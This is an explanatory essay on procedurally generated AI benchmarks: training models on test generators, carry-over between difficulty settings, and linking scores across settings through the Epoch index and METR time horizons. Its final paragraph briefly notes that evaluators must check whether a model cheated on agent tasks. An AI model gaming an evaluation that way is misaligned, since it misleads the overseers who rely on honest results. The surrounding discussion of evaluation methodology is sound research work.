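A harder setting still tests the same ability if the same method solves the problem and models fail for the same reasons. Adding more numbers to a sum mostly meets this condition. Enlarging the boat in River Crossing does not, because it makes a different method possible. The late switch point in the blicket task did not meet it either, because most agents answered before the rule changed and never faced the harder problem.

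For tasks with many similar steps, a tester can estimate step accuracy from short instances and use the formula p^T to predict how often the model should complete longer ones. If the results match the prediction, the longer instances are probably measuring the same step accuracy more precisely. If the model does much worse than predicted, the tester has to find out what else has changed. The model may have started to build on its own errors, lose count of identical symbols, or guess.

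A few extra runs can often identify the cause. Numbering the checkers would show how many failures come from copying. Running each puzzle with and without a complete strategy in the prompt would show how much of the difficulty lies in planning. If the success rates with and without the strategy are equal at a given size, puzzles of that size are a poor way to compare how well models plan, though they may still be a good way to compare how reliably models carry out a plan.

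## Can models be trained on the generator, and does the score predict other work?

A developer can raise a model's score on a generated test by training it on the generator. New items prevent the model from recalling particular answers, provided the settings allow enough different items, but it can still learn the task family. A model trained on a million random 3SAT formulas will have learned what such formulas look like and which methods work on them, even if none of the formulas in next week's test appeared in its training.

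Whether training on the generator matters depends on how the score is used. Someone who needs a 3SAT solver has no reason to care how the model became good at 3SAT. But if the score is supposed to measure reasoning in general, practice on the same kind of puzzle makes it a less reliable measure, much as rehearsing the puzzles in an intelligence test would for a person.

### How a test becomes training material

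Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a supply of problems and an automatic way to mark answers, and a parameterised benchmark provides both. The generator produces a problem, the model writes several answers, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In a common method called GRPO, the program then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

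A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward for that problem, and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25. With the mean absolute deviation as σ, each correct answer gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.67.

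If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The difficulty settings in a benchmark's discrimination window, where it is useful for measuring a model, are therefore also the useful ones for training it.

*REASONING GYM* has more than 100 generators with verifiers, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other areas, and its code is public. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 environments for training. Some of these use tasks that ordinary software does far better, such as sorting a list, because the aim is to teach the model the reasoning steps.

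Public generators make model comparisons harder to interpret. On the harder settings of REASONING GYM, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model, scored 41.5%. The paper takes the gap as a sign that training for reasoning develops broadly applicable skills. But training on similar puzzles could produce the same gap, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

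### Gains inside and outside the trained tasks

The REASONING GYM team tested how far such training carries over by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on several tasks from one category and evaluating it on another task from the same category. Its score rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. The gains in cognition and games were only 2.0 and 3.3 points, or about one or two problems in a test set of 50.

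The team also trained separate models on single categories and tested them on others. Some of the results were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC grid puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |

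Training on algorithmic tasks or games raised algebra scores by more than 20 points. Training on algebra itself added only 11.7 points on the held-out algebra task, but the test sets differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Large gains across such different subjects suggest that the model learned something very general. Part of what it learned may have been how to format an answer, since training also rewarded correct formatting and a verifier may reject an answer it cannot parse. Training a model with only the formatting reward would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

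The team then trained two models on generated mathematics tasks and tested them on the established benchmarks GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Qwen's gain on MATH is about ten standard errors of the difference, so it is not due to chance. The other three gains are about one standard error or less. Training on puzzles can therefore improve performance on human-written problems, but the same training did little for a different model of similar size.

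How well training transfers also depends on the training tasks. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one of six categories of visual task and tested them on the others. Not counting losses, the gains across the test categories totaled 33.1 points for training on cognition tasks, the highest of the six, and 17.1 for geometry, the lowest. Training on geometry also lowered scores on algorithmic tasks by 1.1 points, perhaps because geometry tasks reward reading an answer off a picture instead of working through steps.

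### Training at the edge of a model's ability

In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) automated the search for settings at which a model still has something to learn. They used five tasks from REASONING GYM and called each combination of settings a "level", such as four ten-sided dice. They do not assume that levels can be ranked in a single order from easy to hard, because settings interact. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a small grid with many boxes can be harder than a large grid with few.

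The model attempts each problem eight times, and the program calculates a quantity called regret:

regret = (1 if any attempt succeeds, otherwise 0) − share of attempts that succeed

One success in eight gives a regret of 0.875, and seven give 0.125. No successes or eight successes both give zero. If every problem at a level has the same success probability p, the expected regret is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p

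This is highest when p is about 26%, so the method favours problems that the model can solve but usually doesn't.

The program keeps a list of up to 100 levels and trains the model mostly on those with high regret, and occasionally on levels it has not used recently. It replaces 30% of the selected levels with random ones and changes one setting in some of the rest, most often in levels where the model succeeds only part of the time. This moves training toward harder problems as the model improves.

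The largest gain came on a task that asks for the exact probability of an outcome from rolling several dice. After 500 training steps with the method, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.8%, compared with 33.3% with the best competing method. It was nearly perfect with two or three dice, and scored 72.6% with four and 20.7% with five. The standard competing methods stayed below 5.5% with four or five dice. Without the small changes to existing levels, the method reached 33.5% overall.

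About 28 hours of training eliminated most of the room for improvement that a tester might have inferred from the other models' failures with four dice.

None of the exact test settings appeared in training, but similar ones could have. For example, a model tested on four ten-sided dice might have been trained on nine-sided ones. The gains therefore extend to new combinations of settings within a task. But every test used the same task as the training, so the experiment provides no evidence of a wider improvement in reasoning.

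Gains were also smaller after only 200 steps. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the method scored 50.9% and the next best method scored 44.7%. Most of the improvement was on easy and medium levels, and all methods performed similarly on the hard levels.

### Whether harder settings stay informative

Hard settings offer little protection if a developer can train on them too. The benchmark is in a better position if the model has trained only on easy settings. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *OMEGA*, using 40 generators for mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from the two easiest levels and tested it on harder ones.

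The results differed greatly between subjects. On logic-grid puzzles, training raised the score by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points at harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. After training on the first four levels of a task about greatest common divisors, the model still scored 3% on the fifth.

A harder setting may thus continue to separate models, but some of the gap reflects what each model practised. Two models of equal general ability could be 50 points apart on a hard logic puzzle because one had trained on easy versions. The same difference in training would matter much less in geometry.

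Sun and colleagues tested two other ways of making a task harder. The first was to combine skills that the model had learned separately. Training raised the score on counting shapes in rotated polygons from 13% to above 80%, but most gains on problems that combined two trained skills were 6 points or less. The second was to write problems that look like the training problems but need a different method. Scores on these mostly stayed near zero. On one matrix task, training lowered the score from 70% to 40%, apparently because it reinforced a method that did not suit the new problems.

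Requiring a new combination or method therefore seems a better defence against practice than making the numbers larger. However, the evidence comes from small models released in 2024 and a short training run. Faro and colleagues' dice run used up to 32,000 problems, 32 times as many. A developer could also train on the combined problems once it knew what they were.

Results from other experiments differ on how well training on easy settings carries over. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model by reinforcement learning on easy mazes only. The model reached 96.2% precision on hard three-dimensional mazes, compared with 15.2% for the baseline.

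*Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker carry-over in a game called KUMO. The player has a list of possible answers, such as diseases, and a list of actions, such as medical tests. A guidebook explains which results rule out which diseases, and the player has to find the right disease with as few tests as possible. The easy setting has 4 possible answers and 6 actions, and the hard setting has 12 possible answers and 16 actions.

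Lin, Wang and colleagues trained two small models to imitate perfect play in a medical version of KUMO. Both did well in related medical games. Training on hard games helped with easy ones, but training on easy games helped little with hard ones. In a fantasy version, the models did little better than chance. The researchers conclude that KUMO resists overfitting.

That conclusion is too broad, because the models had only 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and imitated solutions from a single subject. Every version of KUMO has the same structure, in which tests rule out possibilities. A developer could train a model on hundreds of subjects, which would encourage it to learn that structure instead of the medical details.

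### When only the surface changes

A simpler check is to change how a problem looks but keep the reasoning the same. A model that understands the problem should score about the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned mathematics word problems into templates and varied the values in them. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that small changes can cause sharp drops in scores.

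Those results describe the models of 2024. School-level word problems have since become easy enough for models that one with three billion parameters solved 76% of GSM8K in the REASONING GYM experiment. Khouja and colleagues also consider changing a problem's numbers a weak check, since the new problem still resembles many that the model has seen. A model may have learned the general form of word problems so well that new values make no difference.

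They changed the surface much more thoroughly, using 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each problem gives words or phrases in a language few contestants know, with translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar. Experts wrote rules for replacing the letters without disturbing the patterns a solver needs. In Turkish, for example, a suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u. A replacement that separated these pairs of vowels could make the puzzle unsolvable.

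The best scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the rewritten ones. The researchers tested several explanations:

- Memory of published answers: a similar drop appeared on five problems that the Olympiad had not yet put online, so memorisation cannot explain all of it.
- Knowledge of the language: when the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions, but only 2% of the rewritten ones. It could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any clues.
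- Unfamiliar text: in a trial with 172 people and six fairly easy problems, people scored 5.7 points lower on the rewritten versions. Models lost 8.6 points on the same problems on average, but reasoning models lost only 5.8.

On those six problems, unfamiliar spelling could explain the whole drop among reasoning models, since people were affected just as much. The drop across the full benchmark is larger, and among the harder problems it is greater for languages with more speakers, so prior knowledge probably explains part of it. Newer reasoning models also seem to depend less on surface form than general-purpose models.

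Rewriting a problem stops a model from relying on prior knowledge, but developers can still train models on problems whose letters have been scrambled in the same way. Varying the surface of problems also does not guarantee that it will keep a benchmark from saturating. In the study of 60 benchmarks, templated ones were about as saturated as the others.

### Keeping a test separate from training

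The easiest defence is to publish the generator but keep the test settings secret, so outsiders can still check how the program builds and marks its items. But Faro and colleagues' dice result shows that keeping a setting secret may give little protection when nearby settings are public.

*LatentGym* (2026) found something similar with hidden rules. It trained a model on series of games that shared a hidden pattern, so the model could learn from early games and do better in later ones. On patterns withheld from training, the model earned 55% more reward on average than before training. Its reward at the end of a series also rose in four games that were absent from training. A secret rule in a blicket task could likewise lose its value if a model learned how to look for hidden rules in general.

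Keeping the whole generator private gives more protection, but outsiders then have to trust the owner's verifier, and such programs often contain mistakes. Because the rules of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were public, Lawsen could show that some of them had no solution. Testing a model on its developer's servers also exposes the items to the developer, which could work out the rules of a simple puzzle from a few prompts and build its own generator. An owner can restore some openness by publishing each generator after retiring it.

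A third approach is to keep adding task families. Lin, Wang and colleagues plan to add new subjects to KUMO every two months, using a language model to write the subjects and guidebooks. This keeps the method open and saves labour, but a new subject is only partly a new family as long as the underlying game stays the same.

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, went further and had OpenAI's o1 invent entire games. The resulting benchmark, gg-bench, works as follows:

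1. The model writes the rules of a two-player game and a program that runs it.
2. A small artificial player learns the game by playing against itself.
3. The researchers discard games that crash, never end or need too much computation.
4. They compare saved versions of the artificial player and keep a game only if one version beats another more than 80% of the time. The weaker version becomes the opponent, so every game is beatable.
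5. Language models play 30 rounds of each game against that opponent.

Of the 1,000 generated games, 126 remained after filtering. GPT-4o won 9% of its rounds, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. Because the difficulty comes from the opponent, a model can write games that it mostly loses. The generator therefore does not have to be stronger than the models it tests.

Generating the games cost $1,162, less than the $2,547 spent testing o1 on them, so replacing them after contamination would be affordable. But automatic filtering changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20% of the collection to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their rules are harder to program correctly. This narrows the coverage that Yang and colleagues wanted from a lasting benchmark. The researchers checked only ten of the surviving games by hand. All ten were correct, but that result is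 compatible with faults in up to about a quarter of the games.

Verma and colleagues released the games and the code for making more, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. If the model then did well on new games with unfamiliar rules, it would have learned a fairly general skill, though perhaps only for short games that a program can easily run. If the generator is broad enough, practising for the test starts to become the same as learning the ability. Finding out how broad it has to be requires testing the model on tasks from outside the generator.

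### Whether generated scores predict other work

The usual evidence that a generated test predicts other work is a correlation between its scores and scores on something else. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested 23 models on KUMO and compared the results with scores on MMLU-Pro, the reasoning part of LiveBench, and LongBench-V2. Some correlations exceeded 0.9, and the correlations were higher with KUMO's hard setting than with its easy one.

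The researchers present this as evidence that KUMO is relevant to real-world applications, but they compared it with other tests, not with practical work. The models also ranged from small open ones to o1-mini. When models differ that much in general ability, scores on almost any two demanding tests will rise together.

Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to that test, with a standard deviation of 3 points for the specific part. If general ability varies by 15 points across a mixed group of models, the correlation between the tests is

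15² / (15² + 3²) = 0.96

The correlation between the two tests falls to 0.50 among leading models whose general ability varies by only 3 points, although neither test has changed. A high correlation across many kinds of model is therefore weak evidence that a test can rank the best models for practical use.

How well a score predicts other work also depends on the kind of task. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long texts, found that scores on artificial tasks generally correlated less with scores on practical long-text tasks than scores on answering questions from retrieved documents did. More complex artificial tasks correlated better than simple ones. In *S3Eval* (2023), scores on looking up a value in a list correlated poorly with scores on BIG-Bench Hard.

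Some correlations may be weak because the models all score near the maximum. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared questions that a model wrote from documents with questions that people wrote. The scores had a correlation of 0.743 in one comparison, but only 0.276 in another, where the generated questions were so easy that all models scored near 100%. With an adjustable task, the tester can raise the difficulty and check whether the differences that appear match differences on other work.

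None of these comparisons shows that a reasoning puzzle predicts how well a model will repair software or carry out a research project. *PACE* (2026) gives a reason to expect some connection. Cheaper tests already measure the planning, coding and checking that software repair requires, so a well-chosen set of their items might predict success at it. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, is more sceptical of overall rankings, citing competitions in which the rankings changed between the public and hidden tests. Patel proposes judging a set of scores by how well its ranking holds up in new settings.

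Practical benchmarks are also imperfect. Berndt and Ralph (2026) examined nine of them in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* and found that they commonly reduce broad ideas such as coding capability to a few measures. If a model's puzzle score doesn't match its score on such a benchmark, either score may be misleading.

### A puzzle score or a useful instrument

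Defenders of generated tasks can reply that the tasks were never meant to predict practical work. Real tasks mix knowledge, planning, tool use and persistence, so a failure rarely shows which of these was missing, whereas a controlled task isolates one ability. For example, KUMO's guidebook supplies the facts a player needs, so medical knowledge matters less.

This is a good reason to use such tasks in research, and it makes a modest correlation with practical work acceptable. A benchmark meant to isolate an ability should instead be judged on whether its score responds to changes in that ability and stays fairly stable when other things change, such as names, answer format or text length. If it is also meant to help people choose a model or judge its risks, someone has to show that the ability matters in those settings.

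*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) offers a suitable design, though it studied commonsense tests rather than generated puzzles. It compared scores on those tests with scores on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm and indirect requests. It then tested whether the commonsense scores improved predictions for model families left out of the fitting, after accounting for model size and scores on grammar, science and general-knowledge tests. The commonsense tests were uneven predictors.

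A similar study of generated puzzles would need a fair number of strong models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29 models, and more if several are closely related. Testing predictions about specific failures might take fewer. One such prediction is that a model that stops testing too early in a blicket task will also tend to accept the first plausible cause of a software fault. Researchers could check this by examining the steps models take as well as their final scores.

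Researchers could also train a model on the generator and measure its performance on a practical task before and after. If both scores rise, both tasks probably require some of the same ability, especially if a control model trained only on answer format improves less. If the puzzle score doubles but the practical score does not change, researchers can no longer infer much about practical ability from the puzzle score, even if the two were closely correlated before anyone trained on the generator.

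## Can results be compared when the difficulty settings change?

Scores from different difficulty settings don't show on their own which model is better. Suppose a model scored 85% on last year's version of a generated test, and a newer model scores 60% on this year's version, which uses harder settings. The newer model is ahead if the older one would have scored 40% on the new settings, but behind if it would have scored 75%.

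As with refreshed test sets such as LiveBench, the tester can rerun old models on the new version or keep some of the old settings in it. Exam designers call such shared material an anchor. A generator makes anchors easier to maintain because it can produce new items at an old setting.

### A link through one shared level

Suppose model A took last year's test and model B took this year's, with 100 items each. Both also attempted 100 items at the same difficulty level.

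| | Last year's settings | Shared level | This year's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 70% | 60% |

On the response curve described earlier, success depends only on ability θ minus difficulty b. That difference equals the logit of the success rate, ln(p/(1 − p)). Setting the difficulty of the shared level to zero gives

θ_A = ln(0.50/0.50) = 0

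θ_B = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

b_last = 0 − ln(0.85/0.15) = −1.73

b_this = 0.85 − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.44

This year's settings are therefore about 2.2 units harder than last year's. We can use these values in the curve to fill the empty cells of the table. A would score about 39% on this year's settings, and B would score about 93% on last year's. B is the better model, although its published score is 25 points lower.

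B's lead of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.30, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.4. The evidence for that lead comes only from the shared level, but the scores of 85% and 60% help estimate the abilities of other models. If model C took only last year's test and scored 92%, its ability would be estimated at 0.71, just below B's. The comparison between B and C depends on four separate scores, which raises the standard error of their difference to 0.55, too large to tell which model is more able.

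With many models and settings, a program fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. This works even when many scores are missing, but if the scores split into two groups with no model or setting in common, they provide no way to compare the groups.

### Threshold scores

The tester can also report a threshold score instead of a percentage. This is the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. Suppose last year's best model solved 80% of puzzles with 20 objects and 35% of those with 30. A response curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 27 objects. This year's best model solves 70% with 40 objects and 40% with 50, which puts its threshold at about 47. A reader can compare the two thresholds even though the models never attempted the same setting, as long as the generator, prompt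 and budgets stayed the same and every added object makes the puzzle harder.

A threshold score can keep rising for as long as the tester can supply harder items. It shows which model is ahead but not by what ratio, so a model with a threshold of 47 objects is not necessarily 1.7 times as able as one with a threshold of 27. The ranking can also depend on the success rate used to set the threshold. If one model's success rate falls more sharply than another's as difficulty rises, it can have the higher threshold at 80% and the lower one at 50%.

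### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the linking calculation to whole benchmarks. It combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and works out their relative difficulty from models that took more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

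score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version of the statistical model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

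The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last two columns below show the formula's results for GPT-6 Astra (index value 166) and Claude Fable 5.2 (174).

| Benchmark | Slope | Index points from 20% to 80% | Expected score at 166 | Expected score at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | about 35 | 84% | 91% |
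| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | about 13 | 98.7% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models well near its own difficulty but would barely distinguish these two. WeirdML would still show a gap of seven points.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest value on record. Epoch AI estimates that the best value has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so an eight-point lead equals about seven months of progress.

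The index has no upper limit, but it depends on benchmarks that the best models have not yet saturated. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would have no index value until it was tested on a harder one.

The scale is also least certain for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them. New results change the fit, and Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models with no new scores. Comparisons are therefore more reliable between values from the same edition of the index.

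### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure difficulty by how long tasks take people, a scale that readers can understand without knowing the benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results.

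If t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 80% horizon is then h × 0.25^(1/β). With a slope β of 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon h, and with a slope of 0.6 it is only a tenth. METR (March 2026) wrote that its curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, and that this sensitivity tends to make the slope too shallow. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

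Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that a model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

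The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

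The human times contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of the rate of progress than of the exact length of task a model can complete, unless the human times have a bias that grows with task length.

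In January 2026, METR said its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction but were getting worse as the benchmark began to saturate (METR, 2026). It added longer tasks that month, but had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others (METR, 2026). None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had plenty of tasks that could rule out a shorter horizon but few that could rule out a longer one. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, describes the benchmark as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May METR added a notice to its results: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

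METR released a new suite in November, including tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

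METR also added open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and its staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. Such tasks may show weaknesses that the time horizon doesn't capture, but METR can't place them on the old scale without determining how long they take people and what counts as success.

### Lengthening a task until the model fails

A threshold score can be calculated without timing humans. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested over 100 model variants by asking how many identical symbols were in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a". A program tests each model on 16 random lengths within a range, for example 51 to 77. If the model's error is below 5%, it moves to a range about twice as long. After a failure, the program tests lengths near the boundary to find the longest sequence the model can count reliably,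 which Dai and Fan call its counting capacity.

This test has no maximum difficulty. Doubling the length 15 times raises it from about 32 symbols to more than a million and takes only 240 prompts before the final search. The practical limit is the amount of text a model can accept, and every model failed well below it. Models counted correctly up to some length, then abruptly began answering with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000.

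The small number of trials makes the boundary uncertain. A model that miscounts one sequence in ten would still get all 16 right about 19% of the time, and could move on to a range where it is not reliable.

Capacity also changed for several models when Dai and Fan used a different symbol or separator, so a result for the letter "a" with commas is not directly comparable with one for another symbol. Extra reasoning tokens made little difference. But a model that could run code could count a sequence of almost any length, so results from before and after a change in the rules about tools would not be comparable at all.

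### Fixed rungs with harder ones above

Another approach is to generate items at many difficulties and then keep them fixed. nocot-bench, a benchmark published under the account of interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, does this to measure how much reasoning a model can do without a chain of thought, the steps usually written before an answer. *The NCRI domains* describes 76 difficulty steps, or rungs, across 19 domains, with 64 on the main scale and 12 harder ones extending it. The benchmark fits one ability score per model across all the rungs, allowing for the chance of guessing correctly on each. A 10-point increase in the published score doubles the odds of solving any rung, so a 30-point increase raises a 50% chance to 89%.

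Only the 35 best models took the harder rungs, which saved money because weaker models would probably have failed nearly all of those items. The benchmark keeps a harder rung only if at least two models score significantly higher on it than they would by always giving the most common answer. This avoids estimating the difficulty of a rung that no model can solve. But the rule's reliability depends on the significance test. If all 35 models were guessing and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, two or more would pass about half the time, and the benchmark would keep the rung.

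The fitted difficulties show why a benchmark needs to check its harder rungs:

| Task | Rung | Items | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow conditional steps | 2–3 steps | 14 | 0.34 |
| Follow conditional steps | 6–8 steps | 14 | 4.83 |
| Follow conditional steps | 12 steps (harder rung) | 20 | 5.33 |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 1–2 operations | 20 | −3.32 |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 8–12 operations | 12 | 3.68 |
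| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 16 operations (harder rung) | 20 | 2.84 |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 26 operations (harder rung) | 20 | 3.21 |

For conditional steps, the extra rung was the hardest, as intended. For arithmetic, both extra rungs were easier than the hardest rung on the main scale, despite having more operations. With so few items per rung, this may be chance. The operations themselves may also be a cause. One 26-operation expression divides an intermediate result by 98 and rounds down, which gives the same result for many different inputs, so a mistake before that point may not change the final answer.

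A new model can take the same 76 rungs, and its score will be comparable with earlier ones. When models can solve the hardest rungs, the owner can add harder ones and use the old ones as anchors. But a developer can train on the items once they are public, as with any fixed set.

### Where linking fails

A saturated anchor provides almost no information. If models A and B had scored 98% and 99% on the 100 items at the shared level, instead of 50% and 70%, B's estimated lead would have been 0.70, not far from the original 0.85. But its standard error would have been 1.23, and the 95% interval, from −1.7 to 3.1, would have been so wide that the link was useless.

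Many items in existing benchmarks are easy for strong models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted response curves to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Item difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models tested, now long out of date, had abilities above 3.0. In the simplest response model, a model with an ability of 3.0 solves an item of difficulty 1.0 about 88% of the time, and easier items more often.

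Perfect scores cause a further problem because their logit is infinite. Epoch AI replaces a score of 100% with 99.9% before fitting its index. The logit of 99.9% is 6.9, compared with 4.6 for 99% and 9.2 for 99.99%. An arbitrary choice in the third or fourth digit can therefore matter a great deal. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, November 2026) makes this criticism of the new version of the index.

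Training on the shared level can distort it as an anchor even when it is not saturated. Suppose model B's developer had trained B on that level, and without that training B would have scored 60% there, the same as on this year's settings. The two levels would then be equally difficult, and model A would score 50% on both. But the linking calculation uses B's actual score of 70% on the shared level, so it overestimates the difficulty of this year's settings and predicts 39% for A.

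Linking also assumes that the old and new settings test the same ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall index value of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A link made only of software tasks would therefore reverse their order. Models can also change order within one generator if a harder setting mainly makes the text longer. Comparing predicted and actual scores at each setting can reveal when the ability being tested has changed. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

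Different tools or token budgets cause a similar error. If B had used a code interpreter at the shared level and A had not, the calculation would count the interpreter's help as part of B's ability. Many models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose when Epoch AI changed its evaluation set-up in early 2026 (gu-log, *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Many of the outside scores that Ho and colleagues used came from different scaffolds, so the software around the models accounts for some of the differences on their scale.

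Results are least reliable at difficulty settings where every model fails. If the best model fails all 60 items at some setting, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. That places the setting at least three units above the model's ability, but with no upper limit on the gap.

Extending a scale by converting from another measure carries the same risk. When the Epoch index began, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, GPT-6 Astra, 16 points above GPT-5, would have a horizon of about 21 hours, around half of the working week that Faisal reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the index with figures from inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap may exist because the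 companies' own work is messier than METR's tasks, but a reader who applied the extrapolated figure to ordinary research work could still greatly overestimate the length of tasks a model can complete.

### What each design costs

Most of the expense of an expert-written set comes before the first model is tested. By the estimate given earlier, the 50 problems in FrontierMath's fourth tier took roughly three years of one mathematician's time, not counting corrections. Testing another model then costs only the price of running it. If the set saturates, the owner has to pay experts to write a new one.

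A generator moves much of the expense to calibration, which means measuring how hard each setting is. Running five models on 100 items at each of eight settings takes 4,000 attempts. These would cost $600 at 15 cents each, the cost of GPT-5.5 with tools on MathConstraint, or about $3,000 at 74 cents each, the cost of a blicket episode. The tester has to repeat part of this work at new settings and at the anchors each time models improve, but the total is still small compared with the cost of years of expert labour.

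The comparison changes for long tasks. At the $300 per problem that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed on the Erdős problems, 4,000 attempts would cost $1.2 million. Evaluating agents also takes more supervision than evaluating models on puzzles. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day but usually take at least one or two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

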